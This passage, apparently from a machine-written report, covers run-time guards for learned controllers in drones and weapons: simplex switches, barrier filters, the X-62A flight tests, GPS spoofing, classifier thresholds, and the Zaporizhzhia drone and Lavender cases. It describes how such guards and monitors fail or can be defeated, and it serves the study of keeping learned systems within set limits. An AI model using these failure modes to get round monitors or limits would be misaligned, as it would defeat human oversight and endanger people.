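The drone is in $S$ if the backup manoeuvre, started now, would bring it to a safe hover within $T$ seconds without crossing the border. Braking from 30 m/s takes six seconds, so $T$ must be at least six. The guard's computer can run this prediction many times a second. A set built this way is control invariant by their first theorem, because a drone that follows the backup manoeuvre moves along the predicted path, and every later point on that path is also in $S$.

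### Switches, filters and shields

The oldest way to use $S$ is the simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed for trying out new and complicated controllers on safety-critical machines. It has an untrusted controller, a simple backup controller and a switch:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u \text{ leaves the system in } S \text{ at the next check} \\ u_b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

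Here $u$ is the learned model's command and $u_b$ is the backup's. The model has complete control until the last safe moment, when the backup takes over completely.

A barrier filter intervenes earlier and more gently. It needs a number $q(x)$ that is positive inside $S$ and zero at its edge. For the drone this can be the distance to spare after a full stop, $q = d - v^2/2b$, where $d$ is the distance to the border, $v$ the speed towards it and $b$ the braking of 5 m/s². The filter picks the command closest to the model's, subject to the condition

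$$\dot q \ge -\alpha q$$

where $\dot q$ is the rate at which $q$ changes and $\alpha$ is a constant that the designer sets. The drone may use up its spare distance, but more and more slowly as it runs out. For this drone the condition works out as a ceiling on the acceleration $a$ towards the border, $a \le b(\alpha q/v - 1)$. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 per second and a speed of 30 m/s, and leaving delay and position error aside, the ceiling is as follows.

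| Distance to border | Spare distance after a full stop | Greatest acceleration allowed towards the border |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 110 m | 4.2 m/s² |
| 150 m | 60 m | 0 (may hold its speed) |
| 120 m | 30 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 90 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

If the model is already braking hard enough, the filter changes nothing. A simplex guard would let the model control the same drone down to 90 m and then apply full braking.

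Both designs have drawbacks. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that a barrier filter can reach a state where no command satisfies every limit, and that near a boundary its corrections can switch on and off rapidly, which wears out the machinery. They prefer simplex for small computers, but engineers have to estimate $S$ cautiously, so the switch often takes control away earlier than necessary. They put a simplex guard over a controller that had learned to drive a wheeled robot by imitation. The guard's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, under a tenth of the time between commands.

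Some rules concern the order of events. A commander may order that after one attack the drone must not attack again until an operator has confirmed the result. Temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "until", can express this:

$$\square\big(\text{attack} \rightarrow \bigcirc(\neg\,\text{attack}\ \mathcal{W}\ \text{confirmed})\big)$$

The square means "always", the circle "from the next step", and $\mathcal{W}$ "unless and until". Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shielding for rules of this kind in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Their method uses the rule and a simplified model of the surroundings to set up a game in which the surroundings always make the worst possible move. The states from which the system can still avoid a violation correspond to $S$. The shield either offers the learned model only safe actions or replaces an unsafe action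 after the model chooses it. The shield's guarantee covers only events that the simplified model includes.

### What the proof depends on

The proof for a simplex guard is by induction on its checks. The drone starts in $S$. At each check, the guard passes the model's command if it keeps the drone in $S$, and otherwise switches to the backup manoeuvre, which keeps the drone in $S$ by construction. The drone is then still in $S$ at the next check, where the same reasoning applies. Since $S$ lies inside $A$, the drone never crosses the border.

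This is the "for every $u$" in the definition of binding, and it lets engineers retrain the network without redoing the proof, provided nobody changes the guard. For these rules, the fifth premise therefore only has to hold for the guard and the settings. Singletary and colleagues' own guard mixes the two commands instead of switching between them, and its theorem does put one mild condition on the model. The model's commands must not change arbitrarily steeply as the aircraft's state changes, a condition that ordinary neural networks meet.

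The proof depends on physics and instruments. If the drone carries a heavier load than usual and brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs 112.5 m to stop, not 90, and in the worst case it ends up about 22 m over the border even though the proof is correct. The proof must also use the longest delay that can occur, which is difficult because the processors that run neural networks are built to be fast on average. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) address this by splitting one chip into two isolated halves. One half runs the network on an ordinary operating system that they regard as untrustworthy. The other holds the sensors, the motors, the monitor and the backup controller, and a small supervising program (a hypervisor) keeps the two apart. If the network's answer arrives late, the backup controller acts. They tested the design on a balancing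 pendulum and a small rover. It also helps with the first premise, since the network can reach the motors only through the monitor.

### The X-62A flights

The best-known flights of a learned controller in a combat aircraft were in the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and is operated by the US Air Force Test Pilot School. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme began with agents flying simulated F-16s. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the software taught itself to dogfight over "billions" of simulated runs, with rewards for doing the right thing. The simulated agents won all five fights against human pilots. But according to Defense News, the developers had not yet trained them to follow combat training rules, weapons engagement zones or safety guidelines, including those that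 stop a pilot from breaking the jet. The programme added rules against overloading the airframe before the agents flew the X-62A.

The first flights, in December 2022, used simulated opponents and weapons. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results" (DARPA (2023)). In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human pilot in an F-16 for two weeks, first defensively and then on the attack. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. Officials would not say who won. Two pilots sat in the X-62A with a switch that could disengage the AI. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler (2024)), an Air Force article, reports that they did not use it during the dogfights. It also reports a total of 21 test flights and over 100,000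 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Defense News counts the dogfights among the 21 flights, but Air & Space Forces Magazine says all 21 came before them.

The aircraft carried a separate guard throughout. The Air Current describes its "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controller, steadies the jet and hands it to the safety pilot. The team rewrote the learned part repeatedly, sometimes loading a new version after take-off. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said the team left the trips alone while it gave the aircraft to "these completely unproven robots", and that each test was no riskier than normal F-16 flying. His account is a practical version of the argument for run-time assurance.

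The flights do not show which layer kept the aircraft safe, because nobody tested training and guarding separately. The agents were trained with safety rules, safety trips monitored them, and two pilots monitored everything. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* cites a DARPA video's claim that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. If so, that is evidence for a low violation rate of the $\varepsilon$ kind, but it also means the guard had little to do. Neither the Air Force's account nor the press reports give the number of safety trips. If there were none, the flights did not test the guard, and 21 flights are far too few to establish a low violation rate. The trips also end by handing the aircraft to a human pilot, which a weapon on its own over a road cannot do.

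Valpiani, the school's commandant, told reporters in 2024 that there was no way to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning. Guards are appealing in large part because an authority that cannot certify the network may still be able to certify the component that overrides it.

### A pilot told to break the limits

A year after the dogfights, Singletary and colleagues ran a much better test on the same aircraft, the X-62A. Between September 9 and 20, 2024, they put their guard between the aircraft's controls and a human pilot who was told to violate the limits. The pilot stood in for the worst learned model anyone might install. Because he was trying to break the limits, any success in keeping them was due to the guard.

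The guard mixes two commands,

$$u_{\text{act}} = (1-\lambda)\,u + \lambda\,u_b$$

where $\lambda$ is almost zero well inside $S$ and rises to one at its edge. An aeroplane cannot stop and hover, so the backup manoeuvre was a level turn through 180 degrees. The limits were an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a line on the map that the aircraft must not cross (a geofence) and a load on the airframe between 0.2 and 4 g. In one test the pilot flew at the geofence, and the guard banked the jet until it ran parallel to the line. He then spent some 25 seconds commanding hard rolls towards the forbidden side, and the aircraft stayed where it was. In another he tried to break several limits over and over for ten minutes. The team flew 14 test points on five flights, and the geofence and both altitude limits held in all of them.

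The measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g when the pilot pulled hard. To keep the design simple, the team had capped the command instead of computing a safe set for the load itself, and the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the guard's formula describes. The paper still reports a success rate of 100 per cent. A fraction of a g hardly matters for a pilot's comfort, but it is a violation by the definition of binding. It shows how such violations happen when the mathematics is correct only for a simplified aircraft. The model used here treats the jet as a single point and leaves out the wind. The authors point out that a wider margin would have fixed the problem.

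Singletary runs a company, 3Laws, that turns this research into products, and there were only 14 test points. A human pilot also cannot try the thousands of odd command sequences that a faulty network might produce. Still, this is the strongest direct evidence that a guard can enforce measured limits against a hostile controller. The same group had earlier stopped a quadrotor, much like the invented drone, from over 100 km/h before it reached a vertical geofence. The closest test with a learned controller in place of the pilot is a simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a barrier filter applied to a neural network that had learned by trial and error to fly a simulated X-62A. The filter kept the aircraft within its limits once the engineers had tuned the filter's parameters.

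Engineers who plan flights with such guards do not rely on the mathematics alone. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a two-aircraft formation test, adds distance between the aircraft so that a safety pilot has room to recover if the guard fails.

### Limits that nobody gave the guard

So far this section has covered only limits that were written into the guard. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tested what happens to limits that were left out. It corrupted a simulated car's high-level commands so that the car would skip checkpoints or head into restricted zones, and compared several guards over 108 runs each. With no guard, the rate of restricted-zone violations was 0.31. The rate was the same with a simplex guard that checked only for collisions and road safety,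 because a car can enter a restricted zone while driving safely.

Their own guard, which also predicted whether a command would lead into a restricted zone, brought the rate down to 0.15. That is disappointing for a rule about place, which a guard can evidently fail to enforce even with a map. The likely explanation is the fallback, which slows the car and keeps it in its lane. Nobody had proved that this manoeuvre, started when the guard refuses a command, keeps the car out of the zone. Without such a proof there is no set $S$, only a forecast and a fallback that may not work.

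The X-62A's record therefore applies only partly to weapons. Shield AI, which sells the Hivemind autonomy package, was one of the programme's industrial partners. But the flights concerned how an aircraft flies, so they do not show whether Hivemind or any similar product enforces a list of protected sites. A buyer needs to see which limits each monitor enforces, which instrument supplies each fact, and what the fallback is.

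### Time and place in the US directive

The US directive requires a weapon to finish within its limits of time and area, or else stop or ask the operator, which is much like a simplex rule with two fallbacks. It requires testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that weapons will behave this way, but not a proof. Before formal development, three senior officials must verify that the design meets the requirement. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need, and operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or a base are exempt from it.

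This wording dates from January 2023, and a revision is under way. The presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and the 90 days ran out in early September. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Defense Secretary to ask what would offset the risk if the new version compressed testing and verification. That is the right concern for measured conditions. Keeping a weapon inside a box requires no new technology, but someone has to check that the braking figure, the delay and the wiring are what the designers assumed.

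### When the position is wrong

The 15 m in the boundary example assumes that nobody is interfering with the receiver. In war, an enemy can jam satellite navigation with noise, or spoof it by broadcasting counterfeit signals that produce a false position. The directive's glossary lists both among the causes of failure. If a spoofer shifts the reported position by 2 km, the guard can approve a shot well outside the box even though its arithmetic is correct, just as it approved the shot at the combine harvester.

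A false position is still easier to catch than a false label. The drone can carry an inertial unit, which tracks movement by adding up measured acceleration and cannot be affected by radio signals. The physics of its errors is well understood. In a simple case, a constant accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.01 \times t^2$ metres after $t$ seconds, which is 18 m after one minute and 1,800 m after ten. The guard can compare the inertial unit's position with the receiver's and distrust the receiver if they differ by more than the expected inertial error.

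When the guard has to rely on the inertial unit alone, it can widen its margin as the position error grows. For the drone at 30 m/s, the margin grows from 111 m to 129 m after a minute and 1,911 m after ten. By then, the drone is provably inside the box only in a central square about 1.2 km wide. After eleven and a half minutes that square is gone, and the guard has to block every attack with half an hour of the mission left.

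So the rule still binds under jamming, but the enemy can use jamming to switch the weapon off. Armies will be reluctant to accept this. They may add a setting that lets the drone carry on without a reliable position, or use visual navigation, in which the drone compares the ground below with stored images. If a learned model does the comparing, the box is no longer a measured condition. "Inside the 5 km by 5 km box" then depends on a network's output, as "armoured vehicle" does, and snow, smoke and burnt fields can affect that output.

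The designer also has to decide when the drone regains permission to attack. If the guard blocks attacks at 111 m from the border and allows them again at 112 m, a drone flying along that line will gain and lose permission several times a minute. Nesti and colleagues mention the usual remedy, hysteresis, in which the guard hands control back only when the machine is well inside the limit at which it took control away. They also warn that two controllers taking turns can make a machine unstable even if each is stable alone.

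If a jammer stopped at 06:31, the weapon would regain permission to attack at a moment that no operator chose, perhaps with a different vehicle in front of the camera. The directive's stop-or-ask rule suggests a stricter design, in which the weapon never resumes an attack by itself.

### Sites missing from the list

Given a correct position, the guard can enforce the hospital rule to within a few metres, but only for hospitals on its list. It adds the 15 m position error and the distance by which the weapon may miss to the 300 m.

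On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, a US bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA director George Tenet told a congressional committee that July that the planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms-procurement headquarters but had got its location wrong. Staff checked the target against military and intelligence databases, but none had the embassy's correct location, although it had moved there about three years earlier. China rejected this explanation. If Tenet's account is right, the bombs hit the location the planners had chosen, and a guard using the same databases would have found no protected site nearby and allowed the attack.

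No learned model was involved in this. The third premise failed because the rule as loaded did not cover what its author meant. A guard can help a little by refusing to use a list older than, say, 24 hours, since it can check the file's date for itself, but a recent date does not mean that anyone has checked the addresses.

### Whether holding fire is always safe

The proofs above need a fallback that works from every state in $S$. Holding fire nearly meets this requirement for a drone that drops its weapons. The fourth premise is harder to satisfy for other weapons.

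A blocked drone still needs enough battery to fly home. If home is 9 km away and the drone cruises at 15 m/s, the trip takes ten minutes. The guard therefore has to send it home while it has more than ten minutes of flight left, just as it has to brake more than 90 m from the border. A headwind lengthens the trip and a cold battery shortens the remaining flight time, so both require a larger margin, as weaker brakes do at the border.

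An attack drone that destroys its target by diving into it cannot pull out below a certain height. At 60 m/s, with a pull-out that slows its descent by 20 m/s every second and the same 0.2 seconds of delay, it needs 102 m to recover, a distance it covers in 1.7 seconds if it keeps diving. If the clock passes 06:40 during those last 1.7 seconds, the guard can no longer keep the drone off the target. It can still keep the warhead from arming, so that the airframe hits something without exploding. That is usually far better than an explosion, but the impact can still hurt people on the ground, and it leaves a live warhead to clear away.

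Weapons that defend people are the hardest case for these rules. If a ship's gun holds fire against an incoming missile because a friendly aircraft may have entered a protected sector, the gun fails at its purpose and the crew may die. The directive's definition of failure allows for this when it excludes avoiding risk by "never engaging targets". In the barrier filter's terms, no command satisfies every limit, so the software does whatever its designers chose for that case. They can give the sector absolute priority, in which case the rule binds and the ship bears the risk. Or they can let the gun override the sector when a missile is close enough, but that exception relies on the gun's sensors and software to determine whether the object really is a missile.

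## Rules about what the target is, which the model must answer

An inspector with only the invented drone's log would find no violation in the attack on the combine harvester, because the log records the target as an armoured vehicle with a score of 0.93.

Let $c$ be what an object really is, $\hat c$ the detector's label for it, $s$ the score, $C$ the list of permitted classes and $t$ the threshold. The commander meant that the drone attacks only if $c \in C$. The guard enforces

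$$\hat c \in C \quad \text{and} \quad s \ge t$$

This rule about labels binds for the same reason as the limit of two attacks. If the decision component learned a preference for lorries in training, it cannot act on that preference as long as the detector labels lorries correctly. The class filter therefore restrains the decision component but relies completely on the detector, which is also learned.

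Targeting software mislabeled objects before it used machine learning. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the criteria for this class were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, and that they should have been tighter for a war with Iraq. The inquiry could identify the faulty criterion because the criteria were written by hand, whereas an investigator examining the harvester's detector would find only parameters.

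Some objects also belong to no class on the list. Many classifiers divide a total score of 1 among the classes they know, even when the object is an unfamiliar machine. Developers usually add a "background" or "other" class, but the network learns that class from examples too, and those may not have included a harvester. Taking "lorry" off the permitted list stops attacks on anything the detector labels a lorry, but it doesn't protect a lorry that the detector labels a tank. Deleting a class from the network's outputs doesn't, by itself, protect that lorry either.

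### What a threshold does

Picture the scores for "armoured vehicle" in two piles, one from vehicles that really are armoured and one from everything else. The first pile lies mostly near 1 and the second mostly near 0, but they overlap, because some harvesters resemble tanks and some tanks are half hidden under trees. A threshold cuts both piles at the same point. The detection rate $d$ and the false-alarm rate $f$ are the parts that lie above the cut:

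$$d(t) = \Pr(s \ge t \mid \text{armoured}), \qquad f(t) = \Pr(s \ge t \mid \text{not armoured})$$

Raising $t$ never increases these rates. While the piles overlap, no threshold admits every armoured vehicle and excludes everything else.

Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a busy road during the mission, 20 of them armoured and 980 civilian. The rates below are invented.

| Situation | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Armoured vehicles that pass | Civilian vehicles that pass | Armoured share of those that pass |
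|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.70 | 90% | 2% | 18 | about 20 | 48% |
| Threshold 0.90 | 70% | 0.2% | 14 | about 2 | 88% |
| Threshold 0.90, after a shift | 70% | 1% | 14 | about 10 | 59% |

A false-alarm rate of 2 per cent sounds good, yet at the lower threshold more than half the vehicles that pass are civilian. Civilian vehicles outnumber armoured ones by 49 to 1, so a small fraction of them is still a lot of vehicles. If $\pi$ is the share of armoured vehicles in the traffic, the share among those that pass is

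$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The stricter setting lets four more armoured vehicles escape and spares about 18 civilian ones. The commander can make this trade-off by setting the threshold, so in this respect the configuration does control the system.

The last row of the table shows the limit of that control. The commander chose a threshold of 0.90 to get a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent, but the relationship between the two numbers came from a test set, and the guard enforces only the 0.90. If the harvest begins and the road fills with tall machines that hardly appeared in the test images, the false-alarm rate rises to 1 per cent and five times as many civilian vehicles pass the threshold, although nobody has changed the configuration. Replacing the detector can change the relationship just as easily, because a new model may put its scores on a different scale. In either case the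 settings page looks the same as before, so the change can go unnoticed unless a monitor detects it.

The example is favourable to the drone because it keeps the detection rate at 70 per cent, which a real shift could also lower.

### When the score is right and the judgement is wrong

Engineers call a score calibrated if, among all objects that score 0.93, 93 per cent are correctly labelled. Neural networks' scores are often poorly calibrated. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the image classifiers of that time were typically overconfident, and proposed a simple correction fitted on held-back data. But even a perfectly calibrated score is calibrated only for a particular mix of objects, and may not be for a different mix.

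Suppose the developers calibrated the detector on images in which half the vehicles were armoured. There, a score of 0.93 meant odds of 93 to 7, or about 13 to 1. On the road only 2 per cent of vehicles are armoured, so the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying gives

$$\frac{0.93}{0.07} \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 0.27$$

which is a probability of about 21 per cent. Every tank and every tractor looks exactly as it did in the test, and a vehicle with a score of 0.93 is still probably a civilian one. An officer who reads the score as a 93 per cent chance is making a mistake that the software does nothing to discourage.

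Measured rules can limit the harm. If the drone attacks the first two vehicles that pass the filter, and these arrive in random order, the stricter threshold gives an average of 0.25 wrong attacks per mission before the shift and 0.82 after it. The average could never exceed two, however badly the detector performed. But across a hundred such drones, each flying one mission, wrong attacks would still rise from about 25 to 82.

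The area setting is more powerful because it changes $\pi$. If the box is moved to a stretch of road where 500 of the 1,000 vehicles are armoured, 350 armoured vehicles and one civilian vehicle pass the stricter threshold. If the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, five civilian vehicles pass. Much of the separation between targets and civilians then comes from the choice of area.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an extreme case from 2024, in which ten autonomous drones attacked a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets, but he also said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If that is how the weapon works, the safety of civilians in the area depends almost entirely on whoever draws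 its boundary. That person needs to know who is inside, and a navigation receiver cannot provide that information.

### Permissions and prohibitions

"Armoured vehicles only" is a permission, so it fails when the model raises a false alarm and identifies something else as an armoured vehicle. "Never with a civilian seen within 50 m" is a prohibition, and it fails when the model misses a civilian who is there.

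If mud covers the drone's lens, the detector returns an empty list for every frame. Under the permission, the drone then attacks nothing, because the list contains no "armoured vehicle", but the prohibition alone would clear every attack, because the list contains no "civilian" either. A muddy lens would also clear every attack by a weapon that flew to fixed coordinates and used its camera only to spot bystanders.

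The civilian rule needs a low threshold, which produces many false alarms. Suppose 50 bushes, posts and bins stand within 50 m of a target, and the detector has a 2 per cent chance of calling each one a civilian. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, so the guard would block about 64 per cent of attacks when no civilians are present. A commander whose attacks are repeatedly blocked by false alarms will want to raise the threshold, but the detector would then miss more real civilians.

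The prohibition also doesn't protect everyone equally. If the detector finds each person 95 per cent of the time, it misses someone walking alone one time in 20. If its misses were independent, it would miss everyone in a group of three only once in 8,000. But misses often aren't independent, since smoke or dusk can hide all three people at once.

A designer can replace the prohibition with a permission that applies only when the model reports that the surrounding ground is clear. This handles the muddy lens, because a blocked camera produces no such report. It does not protect the woman standing under a tree, because the network mistakes the part of the image where she stands for clear ground, so missing her and falsely reporting clear ground are the same error.

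Permissions also protect things that nobody thought to list. The rule "armoured vehicles only" protects ambulances, school buses and water tankers if the detector can tell them apart from armoured vehicles, even if it has no class for any of them. A prohibition protects only the classes that its author listed and that the developers trained the detector to recognise. Using both kinds of rule sometimes adds protection. But if the detector gives each object a single label, mislabelling an ambulance as an "armoured vehicle" defeats both rules, because the ambulance is then not labelled "ambulance".

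### Recognition away from the test range

Armies rarely publish error rates for their target recognisers, and the few available figures are for software that is now old. Those figures still show how far performance can fall when the scene changes.

For decades the standard data for recognising vehicles by radar came from MSTAR, a US programme of the 1990s that recorded tanks, trucks and guns from the air. In 2016 Chen and colleagues reported that a neural network identified ten types of vehicle in these images with 99.1 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was still 96.1 per cent in a test with fewer types and a steeper radar angle. But the ground in the images was correlated with the type of vehicle. In 2023 Weijie Li and colleagues measured how much each region of the image contributed to the answer, and showed that networks were using the background clutter as well as the vehicle. The training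 and test images shared this correlation, so testing could not reveal the problem. The MSTAR case is documented, unlike the similar old story about a network that was meant to find tanks and learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, for which nobody has found an original source.

Defense One reported in December 2021 that an experimental US Air Force recogniser had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile seen at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it data from a different sensor, looking almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25 per cent of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson said it was still 90 per cent confident in its answers. A confidence threshold of 0.90 might have blocked very little, because the errors came with high scores.

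Weather can cause similar errors. Maven is the Pentagon's system for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. In snow, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent.

Civilian satellite images give a cleaner measurement of how a change of place affects accuracy, because the data are public. In 2021 Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to sort buildings and plots of land into 62 categories of use. It was right 59.7 per cent of the time on new images from the same years as its training images, and 53.0 per cent on later ones. On later images from the region where it did worst, it was right 32.3 per cent of the time, which a buyer who had read only the average would not have known.

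ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, argues that a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do badly on images of Russia or Germany. It adds that such a model gives wrong answers confidently, and that neither the system nor its operators can reliably flag them in real time. ARI gives no error rates, but the missile test is a measured example. An enemy can also cause such errors deliberately, with decoys, disguises or patterns designed to mislead the model.

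These failures do not show how well a detector built in 2026 would cope with snow. Recognition has improved a great deal, and more varied training data would have prevented some of the failures. A commander also cannot use the military figures in the calculation above, because "right 60 per cent of the time" does not separate misses from false alarms. A detector that misses 40 per cent of tanks but never raises a false alarm would be disappointing as a weapon but safe under a permission.

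### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a Molniya, a small, cheap, mass-produced Russian drone, exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killed civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

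The evidence comes mostly from Ukrainian officers and forensic investigators, whose findings The New York Times published in August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains their reasoning. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which were transmitting. Investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars, in the wreckage. None of these clues is enough alone, since a drone on a preset course needs no antenna either. But DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) points out that a drone that only followed coordinates would not need such a computer.

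The investigators could read the computer's memory because it was not encrypted. They found terrain images for navigation and code that showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack. Operators had sent it towards the petrol station, and its software was meant to choose the exact object to hit.

It seems safe to say that the code listed equipment at petrol stations, but nothing more specific. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026), the latest of these accounts, says that the categories included "petrol station infrastructure". DroneXL goes further than the rest, describing readable code "showing a propane-tank classifier". The Insider says the system was "reportedly" trained to recognise propane tanks, Militarnyi says the object was "likely" propane tanks, and ZN.UA's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця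 випробувано в Україні*, a Ukrainian retelling of the Times report, says "probably". Local air-defence officials told the Times that the tests concentrated on pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, but this describes where drones struck and is weaker evidence of what was in the code.

None of these accounts gives the list of classes, a threshold, or a log of what the detector found in the last seconds. They do not establish whether the code had a class for people or any rule that would have called off an attack near them. It is also unclear whether operators could edit the list before a flight or whether the developers had fixed it. Meduza notes that the wreckage Ukrainian officials showed the Times came from two other drones, not the one that killed the three.

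Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people who were sheltering. The deaths therefore do not appear to have resulted from a false alarm. The drone's recogniser may have correctly identified a propane tank, or it may not have found anything yet. Even a perfect detector with permission to attack propane tanks would not have saved anyone on that flight path. A prohibition on attacking near people might have saved them, if the drone had one and its camera could detect people under cover in time.

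The case is poor evidence that learned recognition operates outside its settings, because the target category seems to have been close to what the drone's users wanted. According to DroneXL, the city's acting mayor told CNN that Russian drones had struck petrol stations there 54 times in the 24 days to July 27. Castellanos-Jankiewicz is right that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", but they also selected a petrol station in a city.

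The case is better evidence of how rules are divided in a fielded weapon, since people specified the place to strike and a trained model was to pick out the object there. Even reaching the place may have depended on image recognition, because the drone could use the stored terrain images to stay on course. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, quoted by DroneXL, described the weapon as trained in simulation to hunt specific objects, so every real street differed from its training conditions. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes in order to fix them, which, if he is right, means they were measuring its error rates on an inhabited city.

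### A cut-off on people

In Israel's Lavender system, which is not an autonomous weapon, the permission to target applied to people, and humans set the threshold. According to an investigation by Yuval Abraham, published in April 2024 by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call and based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The system learned from data on known members, then looked for similar features in everyone else, such as changing phones often or sharing a chat group with a known militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

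That total depended on where the army set the cut-off for a Hamas operative, and one officer said the numbers changed all the time. When the definition was broader, the system began to identify police officers and civil defence workers as operatives. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data had included civil defence workers labelled "Hamas operative". No cut-off can correct that, because if the examples teach the model that a civil defence worker is an operative, a stricter cut-off still selects the people who most resemble the examples, including civil defence workers.

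The officers said the army approved the use of Lavender's lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. Taken at face value, that means about 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed were wrongly identified. Among Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents, this is a false-alarm rate of about 0.16 per cent, lower than the strict setting in the road example. Militants were about as small a share of the population as armoured vehicles were of the traffic, so here too a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms.

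Officers then reviewed each name before a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. One source said this took about 20 seconds. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be an error. This check used a fact from outside the model, but it could catch an error only when the person listed was a woman. ARI proposes that Congress require a human decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement, which a 20-second review of this kind would satisfy.

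The Israeli army rejected the account, telling The Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. According to the army, analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and the army's own directives.

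A week after the investigation appeared, The Guardian reported on a video of a February 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University that is hard to reconcile with the first part of this reply. In the talk, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool that starts from known members of a group and finds others like them. Its last steps were to rank the results and set a threshold. He said the army had used it in Gaza in 2021 and insisted that people made the decisions. The talk does not prove that this tool was Lavender, or that anyone used it in 2023 as Abraham's sources described.

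Human Rights Watch drew on the same talk in an assessment of September 2024. It concluded that Lavender appears to use positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers have a list of confirmed members but no list of confirmed non-members. This has a consequence for anyone who sets the cut-off. The developers can count the share $q$ of the whole population above a given threshold, and estimate the detection rate $d$ from known members they kept out of training. These are related by

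$$q = \pi d + (1-\pi) f$$

where $\pi$ is now the true share of members in the population. To find $f$ they need $\pi$, and nobody has measured it. Suppose 1.6 per cent of people lie above the cut-off and the detection rate is 80 per cent. If members make up 1.9 per cent of the population, 5 per cent of those marked are wrong. If members make up 1 per cent, half are. The score, the threshold and the length of the list are identical in the two cases.

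The officers said that the army checked a sample by hand. This can measure the model's error rate, but the result depends on how the checkers defined an operative. If they counted civil defence workers as operatives, as the training data reportedly did, any such worker the model flagged would count among the 90 per cent it got right.

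## Monitors that try to tell when the model is wrong

The usual reply to the harvester problem is to add a monitor, a component that estimates whether the detector is reliable on the current image and makes the drone hold fire if it isn't. Estimating reliability sounds easier than recognising a harvester, which the monitor doesn't have to do. Nesti and colleagues, whose simplex guard protected a pendulum and a rover, leave such monitors to future work.

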